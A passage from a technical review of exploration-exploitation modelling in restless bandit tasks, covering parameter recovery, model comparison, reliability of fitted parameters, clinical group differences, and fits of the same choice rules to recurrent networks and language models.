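A high correlation between true and fitted parameters does not rule out bias. If every fitted φ were twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting the fitted values against the true ones and checking whether the fitted parameters correlate with each other when the true ones do not. Danwitz and colleagues did both and found no obvious bias or trade-off between parameters. Evidently, 300 free choices contain enough variation in uncertainty to separate φ from ρ when people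 follow the model.

The correlation also depends on how much the simulated people differ. With the same errors but half the spread in φ, the correlation of 0.95 would fall to 0.84. Real people may fall outside the simulated range. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, refitted the placebo data of Chakroun and colleagues, using a choice trace instead of a bonus for the last choice only. The 31 participants' estimates ranged from −2.0 to 5.4 for φ and from −4.0 to 22.6 for ρ. Very few of Danwitz and colleagues' simulated people had a φ above 2.4 or a ρ above 14, so their test provides little evidence about recovery for the most extreme participants.

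Tuzsus and colleagues ran a recovery test with 100 simulated people and 300 trials. The correlations between true and estimated values were above 0.76 for β, φ and ρ, but only 0.49 for the rate at which the choice trace updates. With a session of this length, researchers can therefore detect a person's habit of repeating choices, but can estimate only roughly how long the habit lasts.

### How often model comparison picks the right model

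Danwitz and colleagues also simulated 64 people with each of five models. Three models used the Kalman filter, one with the full choice rule, one with the rule without ρ, and one with plain softmax. The other two used a delta rule with plain softmax, and one of these had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. For each simulated person, the researchers compared how well all five models predicted choices left out of the fitting.

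The model comparison picked the full model for 79.7% of the simulated people who followed it. It correctly classified only 30 of the 64 (46.9%) who had an uncertainty bonus but no perseveration. For 26 of the other 34, it picked a model without the bonus.

The low figure is partly due to the simulated values of φ. In the model without ρ, they had a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.76, similar to what Chakroun and colleagues found when they left ρ out. About half of the simulated people would have a φ between −0.5 and 0.5. When φ is nearly zero, plain softmax predicts almost as well as the true model, so picking it is hardly a mistake.

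Daw and colleagues' early restless-bandit study found that adding an uncertainty bonus did not improve the fit, and Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis also found that softmax did better without one. Danwitz and colleagues argue that Daw and colleagues had a limited chance of detecting a bonus even if their 14 participants used one. This concern is fair when models are compared separately for each person. But when Danwitz and colleagues pooled all 64 simulated people, they identified the right model every time. Daw and colleagues' main comparison was also pooled, although over far fewer people.

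Leaving out ρ is probably a more serious problem with the early results, because the simulations always included the true model among the candidates. In 2015, Raja Beharelle and colleagues used a three-armed bandit designed to prevent perseveration, and the model with an uncertainty bonus did fit better. The early null results are therefore weak evidence against directed exploration.

Low recovery may also help explain why model comparison did not always support the bonus in Brands and colleagues' two-step task.

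The percentages above show how often a model wins when it is true. A researcher with real data knows which model won and needs the reverse, the probability that the winning model is true. Wilson and Collins call a table of the first kind of probability a confusion matrix and a table of the second an inversion matrix. In their bandit simulations, a model with value learning and a choice trace won for only 30% of the simulated participants who followed it, but when it won, it was the true model 97% of the time. Random responding always won when it was true, but when it won, it was the true model only 54% of the time, since very noisy learners can also look random.

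In Danwitz and colleagues' simulations, the full model had generated the data in 83.6% of the cases where it won the model comparison, and the model with only the uncertainty bonus had done so in 71.4% of the cases where it won. These figures assume that all five models are equally common. If four in five people followed the full model and the rest followed the bonus-only model, a win for the bonus-only model would be correct only about half the time.

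### What the parameters do to switching

Because the true values are known, simulations also show how each parameter affects behaviour. Danwitz and colleagues report these correlations for the 125 simulated people:

| Measure | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of switches | −0.52 | 0.34 | −0.61 |
| Percentage of choices of the best machine | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total payoff | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

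The simulated people switched machines on 29% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Judging by the published correlations, the three parameters together account for about 90% of these differences, but a researcher can't infer all three parameters from the switching rate alone.

Suppose three people have each just chosen machine A. They all expect 60 points from A, 56 from B, 50 from C and 45 from D, with uncertainties of 3.9, 6, 8 and 10. The table compares these three people, who would each switch to another machine 21% of the time.

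| β | φ | ρ | Chance of leaving A | Share of switches that go to C or D | Chance of staying if A falls to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.98 | 5.84 | 21% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.23 | 0 | 3.0 | 21% | 25% | 27% |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 21% | 12% | 9% |

The person with the uncertainty bonus chooses the less familiar machines most often. The person with only a high β seldom chooses them and rarely stays with A once it looks worse than B. A researcher who recorded only the switching rate would treat all three as equally exploratory.

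The last column suggests a way to separate perseveration from exploitation without fitting a model. Danwitz and colleagues counted how often the simulated people repeated a choice after payoffs above and below the long-run average of 50 points. Simulated people with a high ρ repeated their choices about equally often after both, while those with a high β repeated them after high payoffs but not after low ones. Researchers can make the same comparison in real data to check the fitted values.

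The comparison works best when the other machines are worth switching to. If all four machines have drifted below 50, staying with one that pays 48 can be sensible, and a person with no habit would seem to perseverate. Comparing the payoff with what the person expected from the other machines would avoid this problem, but it would again require a learning model.

### What the parameters do to payoff

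Payoff rose with β and then levelled off, because people with a high β already chose the highest-scoring machine nearly every time. Payoff rose with φ up to about 1.1 and then fell, so their correlation of 0.12 is misleading. People with a lower φ return too rarely to neglected machines and miss their improvements, while those with a higher φ spend too many trials on machines that are probably worse. Chakroun and colleagues' participants had an average φ close to this optimum. However, the simulated people all faced the same sequence of payoffs, and the best φ could well differ with another sequence or a different amount of drift.

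Danwitz and colleagues expected perseveration to reduce payoff, but it did not. There is little evidence that it helped either, because the correlation between perseveration and payoff was 0.17, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 125 simulated people. Danwitz and colleagues suspect the result depends on how fast the payoffs drift and on the range of ρ they simulated.

A simplified case with two machines, a β of 0.23 and no uncertainty bonus shows why drift matters. If the person last chose A and it is still 4 points better than B, they switch to B 28% of the time without perseveration, but only 9% of the time with a ρ of 5.84. If A has become 4 points worse than B, they switch 72% of the time without perseveration and 40% with it. Perseveration therefore prevents some mistaken switches but also delays some good ones. In this example, the two effects cancel out when the last machine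 chosen is still the better one about 63% of the time.

When payoffs drift slowly, a machine that was a good choice on the last trial is usually still good, so perseveration reduces earnings only slightly or even increases them. If payoffs drifted so fast that the last machine chosen was better only half the time, perseveration would reduce earnings by about a quarter of a point per trial. It would also help less if β were higher, because there would be fewer mistaken switches to prevent.

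None of these effects on payoff was large. The simulated people earned about 60 points per trial, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points between people. Total payoff is therefore a weak indicator of how somebody explores.

### What recovery tests leave open

Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario" because the simulated people follow the fitted model exactly. Real people may differ from the model, for instance by having a side preference or unequal learning rates. When Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for one side, they recovered both the learning rate and β much less accurately with a model that omitted this preference than with one that included it.

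Danwitz and colleagues also fixed the Kalman filter's drift and noise at their true values in both simulation and fitting, so the fitted model used the same σ that had influenced the simulated choices. Researchers often fix these values when fitting real people's choices too, as in *Beyond reward learning deficits*, but they can't be sure that people hold the same beliefs about drift and noise.

*Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency*, a brain-imaging experiment with managers and entrepreneurs, instead estimated the parameters of the payoff model from choices in a four-armed bandit. The best-fitting standard deviation of the drift was 6.3, λ was 0.89, and the payoff noise was zero, so the modelled learner treats each payoff as the machine's exact current average. With these values, a machine left alone for eight trials is 6.8 points more uncertain than the one just chosen, compared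 with 4.3 points under the true values of Daw and colleagues' task. The same preference for the neglected machine would therefore give a φ of 0.62 with the estimated values and 0.98 with the true ones.

When Danwitz and colleagues estimated the learning parameters along with the others for several people at once, the fit did not converge. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports a recovery test with a free learning rate. When choices were noisy, the fitted learning rates were biased, and for true rates above 0.5 they depended mostly on the amount of noise. Estimates of the noise parameter had almost no bias. A researcher might therefore recover β well but learn little about how people update their estimates.

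### Checking simulated choices against real ones

A researcher can test whether a model describes real people by simulating it with the participants' fitted parameter values and comparing the simulated choices with the participants' own. This check can show that even the top-ranked model is wrong, which model comparison can't do because it only ranks the candidates.

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) give an example of a misleading fit in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*. They simulated a learner who chose between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. The percentages swapped after 15 trials. They then fitted two simple models to the learner's choices. One tends to repeat the last choice whatever the reward, and the other repeats rewarded choices and switches after unrewarded ones. The first model fitted better, but when they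 simulated it with its fitted parameter values, it could not adjust to the swap.

The repetition model fits well because each prediction is based on the learner's actual last choice. If the learner has just moved to the other symbol, the model correctly predicts that they will probably stay there, but it doesn't explain why they moved. In a simulation, it has to use its own previous choices instead. The same problem can arise in a bandit task, where people often repeat choices for good reasons.

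A model can also fail by performing better in simulation than the learner it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner who ignored the cue showing which action was correct, and fitted a model that used the cue. The model predicted this learner's choices better than those of a learner who did use the cue, because the cue-using learner was noisier. But when they simulated the model with the parameter values fitted to the cue-ignoring learner, it performed far better than that learner had.

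Xie measured how far a model that predicts choices accurately can differ from the process that produced them. For the simulated learners with no bonus for repeating a choice, Xie gave the predicting models each learner's own choices with another learner's rewards. This swap should make a model's predictions much worse if the model relies on rewards as much as the learner does. The typical probability that the true model gave to the learner's choice fell from 70% to 9%, but for a language model trained on such choices it fell only from 68% to 56%. With the correct rewards, the language model predicted almost as well as the true model, although it depended far less on them.

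Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin surveyed about 300 studies in leading journals and found that up to 82% of those with computational models reported no simulations. One check may not be enough. In their second example, an ordinary value-learning model reproduced how the learner adapted to the swap, but not how strongly successive choices depended on each other.

To check the best-fitting model, Tuzsus and colleagues used it to simulate 500 sets of choices for each of Chakroun and colleagues' participants. The model had a Kalman filter, an uncertainty bonus and a choice trace. The simulated participants switched somewhat more often than the real ones. Brands and colleagues found a similar shortage of repetition in their two-step task, so even a model with a choice trace may miss part of why people repeat choices. Checking whether the extra switches follow good or poor payoffs could help locate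 the error. The model may underestimate perseveration if they mostly follow poor payoffs, or make choices too insensitive to value if they mostly follow good ones.

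## Whether fitted values describe lasting differences between people

A fitted parameter describes how a person chose in one session of one task. To treat it as a trait, a researcher needs to know whether the person would get a similar value weeks later, whether other tasks would describe them similarly, and whether the value predicts anything outside the task. These are separate questions, since a preference for the left-hand button could be stable for years and still predict nothing about what the person does outside the task.

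Witte and colleagues studied all three questions in the same people. Each participant completed three bandit tasks, three working-memory tests and five questionnaires online in about 80 minutes, and repeated them all six weeks later. Of the 357 people in the first session, 236 passed the checks on attention and performance, and 175 of these also completed and passed the second. Everyone saw the same payoffs, so differences between people could not come from some of them getting machines that paid better.

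### Stability over six weeks

Witte and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation between people that persists from one session to the next. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others and 0 if first scores do not predict second scores. They mainly used a version that ignores changes shared by everyone, such as practice effects.

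| Task | Weight on value | Weight on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Horizon task (long games minus short games) | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Most of the questionnaires and working-memory tests had coefficients above 0.75, and none had one below 0.72. If scores follow a normal distribution, a coefficient of 0.51 means that somebody in the top quarter at the first session has a little under a 50% chance of being there six weeks later. With a coefficient of 0.11, the chance is 29%, barely above the 25% expected if the two sessions were unrelated.

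Fitting error alone probably doesn't explain the figures for the restless bandit. Judging by the simulations of Danwitz and colleagues, an unchanging φ should correlate at between 0.67 and 0.90 across two sessions of 200 trials. Either people chose differently six weeks later, or they departed from the model in ways that changed between sessions.

The plain switching rate was more stable than any fitted parameter, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.69. This can happen when two parameters trade off against each other, because both can be badly estimated while their joint effect on switching is well estimated. But the switching rate alone can't show why a person switches.

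The horizon task did worst, partly because its parameters are differences between long and short games. If two scores have equal variance across people, the same reliability r, and a correlation of c, their difference has a reliability of (r − c) / (1 − c). With r = 0.6 and c = 0.5, that is only 0.2. When Witte and colleagues used the long games alone, the reliability of the weight on value rose from 0.11 to 0.61.

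However, the coefficient for the weight on uncertainty fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so subtraction can't be the main problem there, and a shortage of data is a more likely one. Witte and colleagues used 80 games, half the usual number, and only the first free choice in each game counts. If the four kinds of game were equally common, each person made 20 such choices in long [1 3] games.

### Agreement between tasks

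The weights on uncertainty from the restless and two-armed bandits correlated at 0.39, while those from the horizon task correlated with the other two at only 0.12 and 0.17. Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. Dividing 0.39 by the reliability of the two scores, 0.51, gives an estimate of 0.76 for the correlation without measurement error, if everything that changed over six weeks counts as error. The two free-choice tasks may measure much the same tendency, but imprecisely. The same correction raises the horizon task's correlations to only about 0.3 and 0.4.

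The weights on value agreed even less, with a correlation of −0.17 between the restless and two-armed bandits. The problem was the model used for the two-armed bandit, Gershman's three-weight model, in which value appears twice, as V and as V/TU. In a recovery test, the estimated weights on these two terms correlated at −0.79. The V/TU term also accounted for nearly the whole effect of value, leaving an average weight on V of about zero, which on its own would wrongly suggest that people ignored the payoffs.

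Witte and colleagues then simplified the models by dropping V/TU from the two-armed bandit and using only the long games of the horizon task. They could then extract latent factors, which are statistical estimates of what several measures have in common. A factor should exclude influences specific to one task, such as a strategy that works only there. A loading is the correlation between a measure and the factor.

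| Task | Loading on the value factor | Loading on the uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Horizon task | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The value factor draws about equally on all three tasks, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions. That is good evidence of a lasting difference between people. Witte and colleagues call the factor "value-guided exploration", but a high score means the person consistently chooses the machine with the higher expected payoff, so "lack of random exploration" would be a more natural name.

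The uncertainty factor mostly reflects behaviour in the restless bandit. A model with both factors gave a sensible solution only for the second session. Witte and colleagues suggest that directed exploration may emerge only after participants have enough experience of the tasks, but a factor that depends largely on one task is also hard to estimate.

A two-factor model fitted far better than a one-factor model, although the two factors correlated at 0.64. People who followed value more closely also tended to favour uncertain machines more, or avoid them less. Jach and colleagues (2023), by contrast, extracted a factor from nine tasks and found value-guided and directed exploration at opposite ends of it. Witte and colleagues suggest that the results might disagree because the studies used different models and treated task-specific influences differently.

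The choice of convention could also affect the correlation. When each term has its own weight, noisier choices shrink all the weights towards zero. Differences in noise between people therefore push the weights on value and uncertainty towards a positive correlation if most people seek uncertainty, and towards a negative one if most avoid it. The sign of the correlation may then depend on the average attitude to uncertainty in a particular set of tasks.

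According to Witte and colleagues, Anvari and colleagues (2024) found no general tendency to explore. Anvari and colleagues used simple behavioural measures instead of model parameters, and a wider range of tasks, including some in which people decide when to stop searching. Witte and colleagues think their factors may apply to choices that let people return to an earlier option, such as where to eat, but not to a job search. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because switching rates in Witte and colleagues' data correlated between 0.36 and 0.49 across the three bandits, about as well as the three working-memory tests correlated with each other.

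### An average person who avoids uncertainty

In the two sessions of the restless bandit, the average weights on uncertainty were −0.41 and −0.47, and the average weights on value were 0.15 and 0.18. Dividing the uncertainty weights by the value weights gives φ values of about −2.7 and −2.6, though a ratio of averages is only a rough guide. Taken literally, these mean that people would give up more than two and a half points of expected payoff to avoid each extra point of uncertainty. Chakroun and colleagues found an average φ of 0.95 in a task of almost the same design.

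Witte and colleagues' choice rule had no term for repetition, so a habit of repeating choices would make φ negative. If the machine chosen last is typically 4 points less uncertain than its rivals, the habit would have to be worth about 11 points to produce a φ of −2.7 in people who don't care about uncertainty, or about 15 points in people with a true φ of 0.95. The average habit in Chakroun and colleagues' placebo sessions was worth about 6 points. The missing term has probably lowered φ a good deal, but it may not explain the whole effect unless the online participants had much stronger habits. Witte and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could refit the choices with a perseveration parameter.

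Leaving repetition out of the model also affects what the retest coefficient of 0.51 means. If people have lasting differences in how much they repeat choices, and φ partly reflects those differences, it will look stable even if their attitude to uncertainty changes. Some of the stability is probably genuine, since the NeuroSpin team included repetition in its model and still found a correlation of 0.49 between two days.

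Participants had little reason to explore in some of the tasks. Witte and colleagues simulated players with different parameter values to see which earned most. In the restless bandit, a positive weight on uncertainty greatly increased earnings, so avoiding uncertainty cost people money. In the two-armed bandit, it helped slightly. In the horizon task, it made no difference, because the four forced choices had already shown which machine looked better, and trying the less familiar one at the start of a long game never changed that.

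This was partly due to the particular payoffs. With Zajkowski and colleagues' noisier payoffs, a look at the less familiar machine changed which machine appeared better in 12.5% of long [1 3] games. The change was correct in about three-quarters of these, so exploring still improved the player's judgement in only 9.3% of the games. Witte and colleagues estimated that in most such tasks the best strategy earns at most a few cents more than a simple rule of thumb. When exploring hardly affects earnings, people have little reason to settle on one way of doing it, so φ could easily vary between sessions.

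In the long games, the average weight on the less familiar machine was slightly positive in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. The horizon effect, an increase in preference for that machine from short to long games, arose because people avoided it in short games and stopped avoiding it in long ones. From the difference score alone, they would seem to be seeking information.

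### Predictions outside the task

Neither latent factor correlated significantly with people's self-reports. The uncertainty factor correlated at 0.15 with a questionnaire on curiosity and exploration and at −0.01 with openness to experience. The value factor's correlations with the same two measures were 0.05 and −0.13. Correlations with mood, anxiety and depression were also very small.

A modest link between φ in the restless bandit and self-reported exploration could still exist. If their true correlation were 0.30, retest coefficients of 0.51 and 0.74 would reduce the expected correlation between the two scores to 0.18, which a study of 175 people would detect about two times in three. Latent factors are less affected by this problem, but the one for uncertainty is weak. Witte and colleagues also suggest that questionnaires measure what people usually do, while a paid task may measure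 the most they can do.

Working memory predicted behaviour in the tasks, correlating at 0.37 with the value factor and at 0.16 with the uncertainty factor. Witte and colleagues describe the factors as highly correlated with working memory and ask whether they measure anything beyond general performance. "Highly correlated" seems too strong, because working memory accounts for 14% of the variation in the value factor and less than 3% in the uncertainty factor. Their version of the horizon task also hid earlier payoffs, so all three tasks depended on memory.

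But the link with ability remains even when the task places no demand on memory. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, gave the horizon task to 416 people in Arizona and kept all the payoffs on the screen. People who did better on two tests of careful reasoning had less decision noise, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.39, and differences in IQ did not account for this. The *increase* in noise from short to long games was unrelated to either test. Overall noise, which is what a single β measures, therefore seems to reflect how carefully people think. The change in noise when information becomes useful may reflect something else, but it is harder to measure because it is a difference score.

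### What differs between groups

Clinical researchers mostly compare average parameter values between groups. Wiehler, Chakroun and Peters (2021), in *Attenuated Directed Exploration during Reinforcement Learning in Gambling Disorder*, compared gamblers with similar people without the disorder. Gilmour, Mackenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease apathy*, compared patients with and without apathy, a loss of motivation common in Parkinson's disease. *Beyond reward learning deficits* compared people in the first years of a psychotic illness with healthy controls. In studies of anxiety, Fan and colleagues and Smith and colleagues instead related parameters to questionnaire scores in people without a diagnosis.

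| Study | People | Terms in the model | What differed | Repetition modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiehler and colleagues | 23 gamblers, 23 controls | Value, uncertainty, perseveration | Less directed exploration in gamblers | Yes |
| Gilmour and colleagues | 25 patients with apathy, 28 without, 22 healthy controls | Value, uncertainty, perseveration | β, φ and ρ all lower with apathy | Yes |
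| *Beyond reward learning deficits* | 75 patients, 68 controls | Value, uncertainty, perseveration | φ higher in patients | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | 501 and 484 people online | V, relative uncertainty, V/TU | With bodily anxiety, less weight on uncertainty and more on value | No |
| Smith and colleagues | 416 people | Value, information, side | With current anxiety and depression, a smaller rise in the information bonus in long games | No, but first free choices only |

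#### Gambling

The gamblers were all men who gambled often and were not seeking treatment. They played the four-armed restless bandit in a brain scanner. The model included perseveration, and gamblers and controls perseverated about equally, so a stronger habit of repeating choices is unlikely to explain the gamblers' lower φ. Some evidence even suggests that people with gambling disorder repeat choices less than others, which would make φ look higher. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* reports that they had a weaker tendency to stick with the same picture in a task where the better option changes, although the difference held only at a lenient 75% threshold.

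The main weakness is the small sample. With 23 people per group, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The groups may therefore still differ moderately in random exploration or perseveration, although the study found no difference in either, and the estimated difference in φ may be too large. According to *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling*, the gamblers performed about as well as the controls in the restless bandit despite their lower φ, but the same people were substantially less accurate in a simpler task with stable rewards.

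#### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

Patients with apathy chose the best of four machines on 54% of trials, compared with 64% for patients without apathy and 65% for healthy controls. They responded as quickly as the other groups and missed no more trials than those groups did, so they had not simply stopped trying. Among the patients, more severe apathy was associated with a lower β and a lower ρ, with a correlation of −0.41 for each, while φ was unrelated to severity.

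Gilmour and colleagues interpret the low β as insensitivity to reward, but the other parameters complicate this interpretation. ρ appears to be measured in points of payoff, judging by the size of the difference between the two groups of patients (3.6). A loss of interest in points would raise φ and ρ as β fell, while noisier choices would lower β and leave φ and ρ unchanged. All three parameters were lower in the patients with apathy, so apathy must also go with a weaker tendency to repeat choices. This is consistent with the raw choices, in which patients with apathy stayed with the same machine on 55% of trials and the other patients on 65%.

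The lower φ is less convincing, because patients with apathy chose the most uncertain machine as often as anyone else when it was not also the best. But people with a low β and a low ρ switch more, and some of those switches lead to neglected machines by chance, which could hide a real fall in φ. The patients with apathy also had more symptoms of depression, averaging 8.5 on a clinical scale compared with 3.0 for the other patients, so the differences may not be specific to apathy.

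#### Early psychosis

In *Beyond reward learning deficits*, participants chose between three options whose chances of reward drifted. The patients switched more than the controls but collected about as many rewards. They had a higher φ (p = 0.008), and their choices were perhaps noisier (p = 0.053). Perseveration did not differ, so a weaker habit of repeating choices does not alone explain the extra switching.

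The paper calls a high φ "uncertainty intolerance", on the theory that the patients sampled neglected options because they could not bear being uncertain about them. Other researchers in this literature would read the same value as healthy curiosity, and they expect people who dislike uncertainty to have a low φ. If a dislike of uncertainty can either raise or lower φ, a group difference in φ is not evidence of that dislike. The findings on psychosis also differ in direction. The paper notes that Waltz and colleagues (2020) identified a subgroup of people with schizophrenia who avoided uncertain options to an extreme degree.

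Patients with more decision noise tended to have more severe negative symptoms, such as poor motivation (correlation of about 0.39). φ was not significantly related to any symptom.

#### Anxiety

Fan and colleagues separated bodily anxiety, such as trembling and palpitations, from worry, negative mood and low self-esteem. Only bodily anxiety had consistent effects across their two experiments. An increase of one standard deviation in bodily anxiety lowered the weight on relative uncertainty by about half in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.03), and neither was corrected for testing four kinds of anxiety against three weights. Finding the same effect twice does make chance a less likely explanation. People with more bodily anxiety also put more weight on value, and that effect was clearer.

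Fan and colleagues did not model repetition, and a stronger tendency to repeat choices in anxious people could produce both results, because the machine someone chose last is usually both the more familiar and the better one. The second experiment also measured something other than choices: after each round, people rated their confidence in their payoff estimates. The ratings of people with more bodily anxiety reflected differences in uncertainty less well. These people may therefore explore less because they notice less uncertainty.

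Witte and colleagues suggest that working memory might account for some reported links between anxiety and exploration, since it was poorer in their more anxious and depressed participants. Poorer working memory could explain less directed exploration. But it doesn't fit Fan and colleagues' finding that anxious participants put more weight on value, because people with poorer working memory put less weight on it.

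In the horizon task, Smith and colleagues found that the information bonus increased less from short to long games in people who were more anxious at the time of testing or more depressed. Most of this difference came from the short games, where information was useless and these people chose the less familiar machine slightly more often than others did (correlations of 0.14 for anxiety and 0.11 for depression). They did not clearly avoid information in the long games, where it was useful. A lasting tendency to be anxious was unrelated to exploration.

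Other studies have found that anxious people explore more. In *A neural and behavioral trade-off between value and uncertainty underlies exploratory decisions*, Aberg, Toren and Paz used a three-armed bandit with changing rewards and found that people with higher trait anxiety explored more and performed worse. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers six studies of anxiety and links their conflicting results to the tasks used. The three studies with ordinary bandit tasks found more exploration with anxiety, and the three with foraging, horizon or volatile bandit tasks found less. This division is less clear than the review suggests, because the review calls Fan and colleagues' task a horizon task, but it was a two-armed bandit with free choices throughout.

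The kind of anxiety may matter as much as the kind of task. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* reports that people with affective disorders showed more directed exploration than healthy people, but that inducing bodily anxiety during parts of the experiment reduced directed exploration. Being an anxious person and feeling anxious in the moment may therefore have opposite effects, and a questionnaire on bodily symptoms could measure some of both.

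*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* offers two other explanations for the low figure in Fan and colleagues' experiments. One is that anxious people want information more when they have to pay for it, and that it was free in that task. However, information in a bandit task has a price whenever the uncertain machine is expected to pay less. The other is that anxious people dislike variable outcomes. To exclude this, Fan and colleagues gave both machines payoffs that varied equally around their averages, but the next payoff is still harder to predict when a machine's average drifts.

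### From a group to one person

A difference between group averages can be real even if individual values are too unreliable for diagnosis, because errors largely cancel in an average. Suppose the true φ is on average 0.40 lower in patients than in healthy people, about the difference that Gilmour and colleagues estimated between patients with and without apathy. Suppose also that the true values within each group have a standard deviation of 0.70 and that the retest coefficient is 0.5, so measurement error adds as much variance as the true values have. The measured values within each group then have a standard deviation of about 1.

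With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.14. The true difference is nearly three times as large, so a study would detect it about 80% of the time. But suppose a doctor measures φ in one person and diagnoses the disorder if the value is closer to the patients' average than to the healthy group's. The doctor would be right for 58% of patients and 58% of healthy people, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

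Eliminating measurement error would raise the doctor's accuracy only from 58% to 61%, because most patients and most healthy people have values in the same range. For the doctor to be right 90% of the time, the two groups' averages would have to differ by more than two and a half standard deviations of the measured values. If the disorder is rare, affecting 1% of the people tested, a positive result at 58% accuracy raises a person's chance of having it from 1% to only 1.4%.

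Hierarchical fitting can hide this overlap. If a researcher fits patients and controls as two separate groups, each person's estimate moves towards the average of their own group. The two sets of estimates then look more distinct than the choices justify. Testing how well these estimates identify patients is circular, because the fit already used the diagnoses. For a fair test, the researcher would have to fit new people's choices without using their diagnoses.

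A parameter might still help to choose between treatments for people who already have a diagnosis. *Beyond reward learning deficits* sorts participants into three subtypes according to φ, decision noise and three cognitive tests. One subtype, with 23 people, had a high φ, and patients in it were more likely to have been in a psychiatric hospital several times (p = 0.02). The paper suggests that this subtype might benefit from training in tolerating uncertainty. But the subtypes are based only on the first session, and the retest reliability of the task measures over three weeks was only moderate. Before doctors could use the subtypes, researchers would need to show that most people stay in the same one when they repeat the task, and that people with a high φ respond better to such training than others do.

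## The same parameters fitted to neural networks and language models

Researchers also fit these choice rules to recurrent networks and language models that play the same bandits as people, so β, φ and ρ can describe the choices of all three in the same terms. Fitting requires only the choices and payoffs, so it works even if the learner never estimates an option's value or its own uncertainty. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the fitted parameters a "projection" of behaviour. The fitted values bring the rule as close as possible to the observed choices, but they don't imply that the learner uses the rule.

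Simple algorithms show how far such a description can mislead, because their real rules are no secret. Zhang and colleagues fitted the full choice rule to ε-greedy learners, which ignore uncertainty, over 300 rounds of a two-armed bandit. As ε rose from 0 to 0.9, β fell from 0.70 to 0.01, as it should. But φ, which ideally would have stayed near zero, ranged from −4.5 to 27. (The highest value came with the lowest β, where φ is hard to estimate.)

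An upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, had a fitted φ of 1.4 in a short two-armed bandit but about −10 in the four-armed restless bandit. This is probably because its bonus depends on how often it has chosen a machine and, unlike σ, hardly grows when the machine is not chosen. A negative φ in an artificial learner may only mean that the learner measures uncertainty differently.

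### Recurrent networks and people

A recurrent network has a memory because it carries its internal state from one trial to the next. In 2024, Tuzsus and colleagues trained such networks on 50,000 episodes of restless bandits and then froze their connections, so the networks could adapt to new payoffs only through their internal state. The team compared 24 designs, which differed in unit type, training method, how strongly training encouraged random choice, and whether the internal computations were noisy. The best design had noisy computations, no added encouragement to choose randomly, and "long short-term memory" units, which have gates that control what the network retains.

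Thirty copies of this network played the same bandits as the 31 men in Chakroun and colleagues' placebo sessions. The networks and the men lost about the same number of points compared with always choosing the best machine, but they chose differently. The table gives medians from a model with a choice trace.

| Measure | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| β | 0.113 | 0.175 |
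| φ | −0.23 | 1.32 |
| ρ | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Choices the model predicted | 79% | 67% |

A positive φ is therefore not necessary for human-level performance in this task. The evidence that the networks avoided uncertainty is less clear, because a model without φ described their choices slightly better, even though their φ was reliably below zero.

Tuzsus and colleagues conclude that the networks perseverated much more than people. This is true when perseveration is measured in points, but a full trace changed the log-odds by similar amounts, 1.9 for the networks and 1.7 for people (median ρ times median β). φ may explain more of the difference in switching. Suppose all four machines have the same expected value, the last one chosen has a full trace, and the other three are each 4 points more uncertain. With the median parameters, people would stay 42% of the time and the networks 71%. If people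 kept their own β and ρ but had the networks' φ, they would stay 68% of the time.

The networks' lower β means that expected value had less influence on their choices, relative to habit, than it had on people's. Their choices weren't more erratic, since the model predicted them better than it predicted people's.

Tuzsus and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity. Besides its choice, each network produced an estimate of how good its current situation was, which correlated at 0.97 with the last payoff. The networks mostly switched when the estimate was low. This looks like win-stay-lose-shift combined with a strong habit, which doesn't require a separate σ for every machine. The switches were not purely random, because the researchers could predict from the internal activity which machine a network would choose on 70% of switches, compared with 25% by chance.

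### Language models in a restless bandit

Researchers were fitting learning rates and inverse temperatures to language models' choices in 2024. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) compared eight choice models and found that, in all but one task, those that value each payoff relative to the others on the same trial most often described the choices best. A language model's β per point may therefore depend on which options are presented together, as a person's may.

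Zhang and colleagues fitted this report's three-parameter rule to language models' choices and to Chakroun and colleagues' human data. In the restless bandit, each model played 15 games of 300 rounds, with a prompt that listed all its earlier choices and payoffs. For models that can write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers varied how much of this "thinking" they allowed.

| Learner | β | φ | ρ |
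|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.168 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.094 | −8.0 | 6.6 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.073 | −6.6 | 12.1 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.103 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.100 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
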